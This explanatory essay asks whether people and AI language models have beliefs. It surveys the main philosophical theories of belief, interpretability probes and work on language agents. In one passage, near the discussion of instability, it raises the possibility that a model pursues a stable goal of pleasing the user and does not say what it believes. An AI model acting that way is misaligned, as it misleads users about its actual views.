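# What It Takes to Have Beliefs, and Whether People and AI Systems Qualify

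## What is a belief, and why is it disputed that machines have any?

A belief is the attitude of taking something to be true, even when one isn't thinking about it. Most beliefs are mundane and go unstated, such as the belief that people have heads or that there is a mug on the desk. People also use beliefs to explain each other's actions, for example by saying that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it would rain. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now produce sentences that sound like statements of belief. They run on language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer as an assistant. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether such systems believe anything, partly because they disagree about what believing requires, in people as well as in machines.

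The everyday use of the English word "believe" is a poor guide to what a belief is. "I believe the shop shuts at six" usually signals that the speaker isn't sure, while "I believe that God exists" expresses a strong conviction. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science of the subject, note the same double use in many languages, including Urdu and Swahili. The technical sense implies neither doubt nor fervour, so someone who is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 believes it. A chatbot's use of the words "I believe" therefore doesn't show whether it has beliefs.

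Having beliefs also differs from having the concept of belief, which is the ability to think about beliefs. A dog may believe there is food behind a screen without thinking about what it, or anyone else, believes. The difference matters for language models because some experiments test only how they handle the concept. For example, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a belief that rests on an incorrect claim, models often correct the claim without acknowledging that the user holds the belief. This is a failure in dealing with other people's beliefs, and it doesn't settle whether the models have any of their own.

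Knowledge requires more than belief. On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if they believe it, it is true, and they have good grounds for believing it. The philosopher Edmund Gettier criticised that analysis in 1963, but most later accounts still treat knowledge as a kind of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a belief, but it is not knowledge because it is false. Similarly, whether a chatbot's answer is true or false does not show whether the chatbot has beliefs.

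People believe propositions, which are expressed by that-clauses. The English sentence "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. One person may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while another doubts it and a third believes it. Unlike a desire, a belief is mistaken when it doesn't match the world. If it is dry, someone who believes that it is raining has made a mistake, but someone who merely wants rain has not.

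### Beliefs out of mind, and beliefs by degree

Nobody has all their beliefs in mind at once. Suppose a woman believes that birds are cute. When she watches a sparrow and thinks about how cute birds are, philosophers call the belief occurrent. An hour later she is filling in a tax form and not thinking about birds, but she still believes they are cute, and the belief is now called a standing one.

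Some beliefs, called tacit beliefs, have never come to mind. If asked whether the solar system has fewer than 11 planets, the same woman will say yes at once. She will say the same for fewer than 12, fewer than 13 and so on without end, and it is unlikely that her memory holds a separate entry for each. These beliefs follow quickly from something she did learn, that there are eight planets. Quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp border between what she tacitly believes and what she could merely work out. Any machine that produces answers on request raises a similar puzzle, since the answer may have been there already or the request may have produced it.

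Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as numbers from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard way to measure a credence is through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a certain restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, since p = 3(1 − p) gives p = 0.75. The ticket is worth 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0 = $0.75 to that person, so that is the most they should pay for it.

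Philosophers have not settled whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one. Lotteries are a problem for the view that believing something is just having a high enough credence in it. A person with one ticket out of 10,000 in a fair draw should have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose, yet many people find it natural to say that this person regards the matter as open and does not believe the ticket will lose. The same person may believe outright that their son is at school, even though their credence in that is lower, because children sometimes play truant.

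### The part a belief plays

Sydney walked to the fridge because she wanted a beer and thought there was some in it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini use this case to introduce the functional role of belief: what typically causes the state, how it interacts with other states, and what behaviour it typically produces. Sydney might have formed her belief because she saw her flatmate put six bottles on the top shelf that afternoon. She might then have inferred, without much thought, that she need not stop at the shop and that there would be enough for a guest. After dinner, the belief and her desire for a beer led her to open the fridge. Had she seen the flatmate take the bottles to a party, she would have drawn other conclusions and gone to the shop.

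Sydney's belief gets her off the sofa only because she also likes beer. If she disliked it, she could hold the same belief and stay where she was. A belief is only loosely linked to any single piece of behaviour, which is why the definition needs the word "typically". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. His silence doesn't show that he lacks the belief. Inferring a chatbot's beliefs from its output is similarly difficult, because the output also depends on what its training has rewarded.

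Although the link is loose, psychologists can treat beliefs as causes and manipulate them. In one design, experimenters give some smokers ordinary cigarettes and others cigarettes without nicotine. They then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. Two of the resulting four groups have a false belief, which lets the experimenters separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the drug. Mandelbaum and Ballarini cite 2015 work by Gu and colleagues in which believing they were getting nicotine reduced smokers' cravings more than actually getting it.

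Defining belief by its functional role leaves open what a believer is made of. A hard drive, for example, can be plastic or steel and can work by magnetism or by laser, because what makes it a hard drive is what it does in a computer. If belief is similar, a silicon machine could have beliefs, provided it has states with the right causes and effects. Theories of belief disagree about whether filling the role is enough or whether a believer also needs stored inner representations or conscious experience.

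### What a language model is, and how researchers look inside one

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors at some task. A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the earlier tokens, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". To generate a passage, the software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

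Developers call this stage pretraining, and it often uses trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it "highly capable but hardly useful". In posttraining, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on sample exchanges, and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it comes to favour helpful and honest ones. They may also reward it for correct results in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers also train some models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

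A network trained only to predict text may also learn to translate or solve mathematical problems, so its training objective doesn't fully describe what it does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that such a network only predicts text and therefore believes nothing. The argument also ignores posttraining, which optimises the network for things other than prediction. Rebutting it removes one argument against machine belief, but gives no positive reason to think that any machine has beliefs.

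For that, researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. As a model processes a sentence, its units take on numerical values, all of which researchers can record. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a particular piece of information off these values. For example, the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", because its subject is plural even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether a model registers that the subject is plural, researchers record its activity on many sentences with subjects known to be singular or plural, train a probe to tell the two apart, and test the probe on new sentences.

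A probe that does well shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To check, researchers erase the information about singular and plural, leave the rest of the activity alone as far as they can, and see whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model got more verbs wrong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports an intervention on something closer to a belief about the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers broke the model's activity down into recognisable concepts and found that activity for Texas contributed to the answer. When they suppressed it and switched on the activity for California, which they had identified from a matching prompt about Oakland,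 the model answered "Sacramento".

Something inside the model that represented Texas was therefore helping to produce the answer. It is less clear how often models work this neatly. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Whether the model *believes* that Dallas is in Texas also depends on what else a belief requires.

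### The dispute

Philosophers argued about machine belief long before there were chatbots. Their stock examples were thermostats and chess computers, which counted as believers only on the most permissive theories or in a derivative sense. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that belief requires language, which rules out infants and animals, even though they can see, act and remember. Language models, by contrast, have plenty of language but, in their basic form, no eyes or limbs.

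In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) writes that chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, "but they don't actually have any", because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She presents this as her view, not as a finding. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are closer to the opposite view. They conclude that "highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs" because they found that a single inferred number, read as a credence, predicts much of how such a model will respond to many different questions about the same case.

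These positions conflict less than they seem to. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open, and grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Mitchell's objection is about what a chatbot is, so predicting its answers, however accurately, would not address it. The dispute still matters for testing whether an AI system lies. To deceive is to mislead *knowingly*, so such a test must assume that the system takes something to be true.

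The word "belief" alone can disrupt a discussion. The blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts, "more or less" as the blogger overheard it, a talk on how language models make medical decisions. Someone in the audience asks, "Beliefs!? Why must you use the word beliefs?" The speaker switches to "subjective distributions", then to "belief-like representation", and eventually to "pseudo-probability vectors", but each new term draws another objection.

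Before conceding, the speaker makes the stronger point that the beliefs people report change with how they are asked, often break the rules of probability, and do not always explain what they do later. Perhaps people can have beliefs despite such lapses, in which case the lapses alone cannot disqualify a machine. Or perhaps people have fewer beliefs than we assume, and one reply under the post suggests that humans arguably have none. Jessica does not recommend using the word casually, but says she has never seen anyone object to "beliefs" when the believer is an idealised rational agent in a theory.

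Behind the quarrel over the word are seven conditions that various writers have set for belief, or for something close to it:

- A believer needs contact with the world, and critics doubt that a system can get this from text, which links words only to other words.
- It must be able to tell its own ideas from reality, as the late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith required of anything that takes an object to be an object.
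- Its beliefs must be reasonably consistent, and must not change whenever someone rewords the question.
- It must have an inner state that carries the belief and that it actually uses, for which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose the criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.
- Its beliefs must answer to evidence, so that it is at least capable of revising them when the evidence turns against them.
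- Something must be at stake for it, so that being wrong matters to the believer and not only to the people who rely on it.
- It must be conscious, or else count at best as an in-between case, as the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*.

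## What do the main theories of belief require?

Philosophers who set conditions for belief usually start from a theory of what a belief is. Representationalists look for a stored inner representation that plays the right causal role. Dispositionalists ask how a creature is inclined to act, think and perhaps feel, and interpretationists ask whether attributing beliefs to it makes sense of its behavior. Some philosophers doubt that anything has beliefs, and others would rather study machines without settling whether they have beliefs.

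An example from Schwitzgebel shows how the theories differ. A robot that assists nurses leaves a patient's pills in the second drawer on the left, and someone moves them while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot rolls to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether somebody moved them. A human nurse who had left the pills there would do the same, and anyone watching would say she believed they were still in the drawer. Because the pills were moved, their real location can't explain the trip to the drawer. The explanation must refer to something about the nurse, or the robot, that gets the location wrong.

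### Representationalism: a sentence in the head

Representationalism is probably the dominant view among philosophers, according to Schwitzgebel's *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), although he rejects it. On this view, believing something means having a representation with that content stored in the mind, ready for use in reasoning. Sydney, who went to the fridge for a beer, would have retrieved a stored representation that the fridge contained beer.

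Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, thought that these representations resemble sentences in an inner "language of thought". Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. We would expect this if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, as a speaker builds sentences from words. The theory also explains how people can believe, doubt or hope the same thing, since the mind can use one inner sentence in several ways.

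*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Fodor's three requirements for the states that a psychological theory calls beliefs and desires. The states must have content that the world can match or fail to match, and they must cause things. The generalisations of everyday psychology must also be largely true of them, for instance that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

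Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum rely on experimental psychology more than on everyday generalisations. On their view, a stored representation is a belief if it follows the laws that psychologists have found for how people acquire, store and change beliefs. One of these laws is that people feel discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, when they meet evidence against something they believe, and try to relieve it in the easiest way, which is often not the most rational.

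In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had volunteers turn knobs, a task designed to be boring. They then asked the volunteers to tell the next participants that it was fun, and paid some of them $20 and others $1. The volunteers who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but $1 was not. Lying for so little clashed with the volunteers' belief that they were decent people, and they removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that explanations like this work only if beliefs are inner states that interact and change each other, often without the person noticing. A list of what the volunteers were inclined to say before and after would record the change but not explain it.

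Representationalists also argue that the form of a belief affects behaviour. People told to pile up the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions describe the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group has stored its task with two negations, which take extra time to process.

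Gradual forgetting is a hard case for the theory that beliefs are stored representations. In college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Years later he could have picked it out from a list but not recalled it unaided, and eventually he forgot it altogether. There was no moment when he stopped believing that this was the friend's surname. Yet if a representation is either stored or not, it seems there should have been one. Representationalists distinguish storage from access, and reply that the name may stay in memory while fewer and fewer mental processes can access it.

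The reply works well for the forgotten name, because recalling and recognising are plausibly two ways of reaching one memory. But it makes belief depend less on what people would ordinarily say about each other. Few people would say they believe something they reject as absurd, yet Mandelbaum holds that someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it even while rejecting it, because the representation gets stored and begins to influence their thinking.

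According to representationalists, the nurse believes that the pills are in the second drawer because her memory represents them as being there and this representation leads her to go to that drawer. The robot believes it too if its memory contains an entry with the same content and the entry guides where it goes. Engineers could check by changing the entry to the third drawer and seeing where the robot goes. If it went to the second drawer at noon every day whatever its memory contained, it would not have the belief.

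Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version requires more of the robot, because the laws they cite describe human minds. Suppose the robot calmly revised all its beliefs whenever the evidence changed, including beliefs about its own competence. It would be more rational than the nurse, and would therefore break the law of dissonance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that some philosophers object that theories of this type are "chauvinistic". A representationalist can avoid the objection by requiring only Fodor's three conditions, but then loses some of the scientific detail that made Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version attractive.

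### Dispositionalism: a pattern of acting, thinking and feeling

Schwitzgebel's own theory requires no particular internal structure. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, he says, is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing the friend wear them. These are dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain conscious feelings and to draw certain conclusions. Each takes effect only if nothing interferes, so someone who finds the dungarees hideous may keep quiet when a sensitive friend is proud of a new pair.

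Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who acts and reacts as extraverts do. Something in the brain produces this pattern, but a person with a very different brain and the same pattern would be just as extraverted.

In his main argument, Schwitzgebel asks the reader to imagine an alien whose mind works as differently from a human one as possible. The alien sees an online advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would buy a pair only as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them by choice. He expects most people to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without first asking how it stores information.

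He also has a practical argument. People want to know what others believe so they can predict what those others will do, feel and conclude. If the word "believe" applied only to creatures with human mental machinery, people would need another word for what humans and the alien have in common, and that word would be more useful.

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reply that most beliefs don't dispose anyone to do anything in particular. Someone who believes it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. Most people who believed a cup contained hemlock would leave it alone, but Socrates believed this and drank it. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any typical effects, except perhaps a readiness to say so, which depends on wanting to be informative.

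Moore and Botterill reject the comparison with personality traits because greed and a short temper, unlike beliefs, show themselves in fairly definite ways. They liken defining a belief by its effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various forms of transport. In their view, beliefs are stored information, which produces the dispositions when it combines with a person's desires and circumstances.

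Schwitzgebel's theory partly answers Moore and Botterill's argument, because he counts unusual responses as part of the pattern. Someone who wants to put off a suitor might wear plaid dungarees *because* they are hideous, and being disposed to do that is part of believing that they are. The responses therefore can't be fully listed, and Schwitzgebel relies on people's everyday skill in recognising new ones. Moore and Botterill's argument succeeds against anyone who defines each belief by a fixed list of typical behaviour, but Schwitzgebel faces a narrower question about what makes such different responses belong to one belief. The obvious answer is that they all make sense given the information that the dungarees are hideous, and a representationalist can say this more easily than he can.

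Dispositionalism does well with mixed cases. Suppose Ben gets an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed. He complains about it to his wife and plans another route, but the next morning he drives to the bridge as usual. Schwitzgebel would say that Ben partly fits the pattern for believing that the bridge is closed, and that there is nothing more to find out. Moore and Botterill think there is. Perhaps an old belief that the bridge is open still controls Ben's driving, or perhaps he was half asleep and acting from habit. These explanations lead to different predictions, for example about what he would do on an unfamiliar route, so the representationalists seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

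The nurse with the missing pills fits the whole pattern. She goes to the drawer, would tell a colleague that the pills are there, and feels surprised to find it empty. The robot might do and say the same things, but if it isn't conscious, it feels no surprise. On Schwitzgebel's theory, it is then at best an in-between case of a believer. He suggests saying instead that the robot has a belief*, meaning that it shows the behavioural pattern of belief, whether or not it is conscious. The nurse and the robot both believe* that the pills are in the drawer, which explains why they go there.

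If the robot turned out to be conscious in the right way, its belief* would count as a belief. If it went to the drawer but told colleagues that the pills were somewhere else, or if it then offered the patient an empty hand, it might not even have the belief*. Other dispositionalists, such as Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus, leave feelings out of the pattern, so they could already count the robot as a believer. Schwitzgebel expects that once such robots are common, people will probably just say that the robots believe things, since the asterisk is hard to pronounce.

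### Interpretationism: whatever makes sense of the behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when supposing that it does explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald 2024). For example, to predict a chess computer's next move, an opponent could study the physics of its circuits or its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and work out what a rational player would do in its position. Daniel Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. In his view, any system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

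Donald Davidson started from the problem of working out what a complete stranger believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. David Lewis called the stranger Karl and let the interpreter know every physical fact about him, including what is going on in his brain. Chalmers (2025) retells Lewis's version in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

The difficulty is that what Karl says depends on both what his words mean and what he believes. Suppose he says "Es regnet" whenever it rains. If the interpreter assumes that Karl is usually right about the weather, she can conclude that the sentence means that it is raining. If he later says it on a dry day because he has mistaken a garden sprinkler for rain, she can conclude that he has a false belief. She is applying the principle of charity, the assumption that a speaker is mostly right and consistent. Davidson held that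 a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about someone's beliefs. This view has some appeal, since people learn to attribute beliefs from what others say and do, without looking inside their heads.

A common objection to interpretationism is that it attributes beliefs too widely. A thermostat, for example, behaves as if it believed that the room was cold and wanted it to be warmer. Interpretationists like Dennett reply that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than its physics or design does, and a thermostat's wiring diagram already explains its behavior well enough. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that the theory still attributes too many mental states to AI systems. Schwitzgebel points out that if a piece of solid balsa wood somehow always acted exactly like someone who believes that plaid dungarees are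 hideous, interpretationists would have to say that the wood believes this too. Such a piece of wood is physically impossible, but the theory implies that nothing inside it could count as evidence against its having the belief.

More than one interpretation can also fit the same believer. The nurse at the empty drawer may believe that the pills are there and want to give them to the patient. Or she may know where they are and want to look as though she doesn't. More evidence about her would normally rule out one of these interpretations. But if both fitted all possible evidence about her behaviour, an interpretationist who allows only such evidence would have to accept that neither was uniquely correct. A representationalist could still hope to settle the matter by finding out what was stored in her memory.

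On this theory, the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer for the same reason the nurse does. Attributing that belief to the robot explains why it goes there, asks who moved the pills, and then searches the room. The theory would not attribute the belief if a simpler explanation worked as well. For example, if the robot went to the second drawer even after watching someone take the pills out, a timetable would explain its movements better than a belief. Davidson would have required more than good predictions, since he thought that a believer needs language and the concept of belief.

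None of these theories counts a robot that runs on a timetable as a believer. They disagree about a robot that behaves perfectly but has nothing inside that stands for the drawer or the pills. An interpretationist would still call it a believer, but a representationalist wouldn't. Schwitzgebel would say it has the belief*, but that whether it has the belief depends on whether it is conscious.

### Doing without belief, or without deciding

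Eliminativists think there may be no beliefs at all. Paul and Patricia Churchland treat everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory of how people work, and theories can turn out to be false. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, then discovered that it doesn't exist. In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that beliefs could also turn out not to exist. He thought that everyday psychology explains little about sleep, learning or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and fits badly with what neuroscientists have found.

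If he is right, neither the nurse nor the robot believes anything about the pills. Each goes to the drawer because of some physical state, which a mature science will describe in better terms than "belief". Eliminativists struggle to explain why talk of beliefs works so well. A colleague who knows where the nurse last saw the pills can quickly predict where she will look, and no brain scan can match that. The case for eliminativism would also collapse if neuroscientists found brain states that corresponded neatly to particular beliefs.

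The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko takes a milder position, which he calls anti-realism. As Schwitzgebel describes it, Posłajko thinks ordinary people picture beliefs as separate stored states that cause what they do. If the mind contains no such states, the picture is misleading and the concept needs revising, but it can still be true, and useful, to say that the nurse believes the pills are in the drawer. Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept doesn't imply this much. People say she opened the drawer because of what she believed, but they also say a glass broke because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

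Posłajko's view matters for machines mainly because it implies that no deep fact about belief stops people from changing how they use the word. Schwitzgebel thinks Posłajko should therefore welcome extending it to robots, although Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing. Whether the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer would then depend partly on how people choose to use the word "belief", and the answer could change depending on whether talking this way proved useful.

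Chalmers wants to study AI systems without waiting for that choice. He proposes a category of "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes belief-like states in things that may not have minds. A thermostat may not believe anything, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. The category also includes map-like representations, such as a mouse's record of where things are, which don't have the structure of sentences. Chalmers agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms and expects researchers to refine them, but he thinks researchers still need something that serves the same purpose. An AI system that represents a war as having started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal, and researchers could not tell the two apart from a list of the concepts active inside each system.

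Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* suggests the term *quasi-belief*, which depends only on behaviour. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. Chalmers borrows this definition from interpretationism but doesn't offer it as a theory of belief. The robot quasi-believes that the pills are in the drawer, and so does the nurse, who presumably also believes it. Quasi-belief is close to Schwitzgebel's belief*, except that it is defined by how behaviour can be interpreted rather than by a pattern of dispositions.

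The software engineer Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-states are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its users. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree. Congdon's example shows that we learn rather little by establishing that a chatbot has a quasi-belief, and that anyone who wants to know whether it really believes what it says still needs the theories of belief. The objection doesn't refute Chalmers, who is only defining a term.

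### Applying the theories to AI systems

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that no theory of belief is needed to answer the question. In a 2025 book, they start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They reason that answering a question implies knowing things, and that knowing something implies believing it. On their view, giving an answer is also an action, and actions imply intentions and desires. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", in a passage that *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes.

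Each of these steps is plausible for people. The weak point is the starting observation. In a sense, a speaking clock answers the question of what time it is, but nobody concludes that it knows the time. ChatGPT can handle a much wider range of questions, so it is more natural to take "answers" literally in its case. A sceptic can still add an asterisk to mark a non-literal use, as Schwitzgebel does when he writes that a robot might "say*" where the pills are. If ChatGPT only answers* questions, it follows only that it believes* things. The argument is strongest against people who say without qualification that ChatGPT answered their question but deny that it believes anything.

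Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theories to what they call language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files for storing observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a record, written in English, of what it has observed. The program selects the important and relevant entries and gives them to the language model, which writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One inhabitant, which began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into the plan.

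An interpretationist would find that behaviour hard to explain without mentioning the party. Dispositionalists whose accounts leave out feelings would also attribute beliefs and desires to the agent, but Schwitzgebel would consider it a borderline case unless it were conscious. Smallville's agents also appear to meet the requirements of Fodor's representationalism, because the sentences in their files can be true or false and affect what the agents do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini joke that the agents' language of thought is English. They allow that a theory tied to human psychology, such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, might exclude the agents.

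The nursing robot would be an easy case if it worked like this, because we could open its file and read where it believed the pills were. A language model by itself has no such file. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs and desires anyway. They divide the question into whether the models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. They checked the models against several theories of what makes an inner state represent something, and concluded that the models have robust inner representations. They think the question about dispositions is still open.

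Some of their evidence about action comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that the older of two ChatGPT models tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder. The newer one did not change its offers, but after playing the proposer it tended to ask for less as the responder. Coding agents provide more impressive evidence. They break a large task into steps, write and test code, and change their approach when a test fails. It is hard to describe this behavior without mentioning what they take the code to contain and what they are trying to achieve. But users set these goals, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last one.

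Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat. If a small change in the wording of a question leads to a very different answer, it is hard to see a single set of beliefs behind both. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess on Tuesday needn't agree with an agent writing poetry on Monday. This would explain differences between conversations but not contradictions within one. The second is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. In that case its answers are poor evidence of its beliefs, and an interpretationist with little else to go on would struggle to say what it believes.

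Representationalists have more evidence to use, because researchers can record everything that happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect it to be easier to settle whether models have beliefs under representationalism than under interpretationism. Instability remains a problem for both theories, since a representation that guides a model's behavior under one wording of a question but not another may not function as a belief.

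## How must an inner state be connected to the world?

The nursing robot goes to the second drawer because of an entry in its memory. Something must make that entry about the drawer, or it would just be a pattern of charge that steers the wheels and couldn't be right or wrong about anything. Many philosophers try to explain a state's content by physical facts, such as what causes the state and what it does, because an explanation that relied on someone to interpret the state would already assume a mind. According to Millière and Buckner, these naturalistic theories have converged on two conditions, that the state carries information about something and that the system uses that information.

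Smoke carries information about fire because fires reliably cause smoke. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Fred Dretske's strict account, on which a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given the state and normal background conditions. Looser accounts require only that the state makes p more likely, so that P(p | state) > P(p). A state can also carry information about something that doesn't cause it. A low barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because falling air pressure causes both.

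Carrying information about the world can't be enough to make an inner state a belief, because so many things carry information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use it. The system must also use the information, and the tests with singular and plural subjects checked both conditions. The probe tested whether the information was present in the model, and erasing it showed whether the model used it.

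### How a state can be wrong

A frog has nerve cells that fire when a fly passes and make its tongue shoot out. The cells carry information about flies, and the frog uses it. But bees sometimes set the cells off too. If the cells stand for whatever makes them fire, they stand for "fly or bee", and they are correct when a bee goes by. Requiring that the frog use the information doesn't help, because it snaps at both. On this account the frog never makes a mistake, so the state can't be a belief, because beliefs must be capable of being wrong.

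Teleosemantic theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Dretske, solve this by appealing to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Similarly, frogs with these cells survived because the cells helped them catch flies. A cell that fires at a bee therefore fails to perform its function, just as a heart that stops pumping does.

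Millikan thinks the cells stand for something like food, because that is what had to be there for the snapping to feed the frog. Dretske thinks a state's content depends on what it indicated when it acquired its role in steering behaviour, which may have happened through learning rather than evolution. Karen Neander, writing about toads, holds that such cells stand for small, dark, moving things. On her view, a toad that snaps at a bee has represented it correctly, even though the bee is bad to eat. Function makes error possible, but the theories disagree about which cases are errors. The same disagreement arises for language models.

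Fodor tried to account for error without appealing to history. A mule painted to look like a zebra may make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras have that effect. Zebras would have it even if nobody had ever painted a mule. On his account, the thought is therefore about zebras, and someone who has it in response to the mule is mistaken.

Davidson's swampman, from 1987, is the standard test case for theories on which beliefs require a history. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, greets Davidson's friends and goes back to work on his philosophy. Neither evolution nor learning has shaped the copy, so on Millikan's and Dretske's theories it has no beliefs, at least to begin with. Davidson agreed that it couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them.

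Many people find it hard to accept that swampman has no beliefs, since the copy would look for its keys in the right place. Millikan's defenders can reply that a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery if it didn't come from the mint. Language models aren't swampmen, because training produced their weights, and people copy those weights because of what training made the models do. Anyone who thinks history matters must therefore ask what the training selected for. If someone is sure that swampman has beliefs, they can't disqualify a machine merely for having the wrong history.

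### Maps and webs of inference

Some states may get their content partly from how they relate to one another. A street map is about a town because distances between marks on the paper match distances between places. Nicholas Shea holds that inner states can represent in this way if the relations among them match the relations among the things they represent, and if the system succeeds because of that match. Without the second requirement, the theory would be trivial, because one can find some match between almost any two collections of things.

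Training on text alone can give a model a good deal of internal structure that matches the world. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples where the 1 lay to the north or east, the model could also label grids where the 1 lay to the south or west. It succeeded even when the experimenters rotated the grids so that the usual directions no longer applied. In a similar test with colours, examples of reds helped it find the numerical codes that computers use for blues. Gurnee and Tegmark found that activity inside Llama 2, another text-only model, laid out the world's cities and landmarks much as a map does.

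Conceptual role theories, which Ned Block developed in the 1980s, go further and explain a concept's meaning by the inferences it is used in. This works well for "and", since someone who infers P from "P and Q", and "P and Q" from P together with Q, has nothing more to learn about what it means. Piantadosi and Hill, who defend language models on these grounds, point out that "perpetual motion machine" has meaning even though it refers to nothing that exists.

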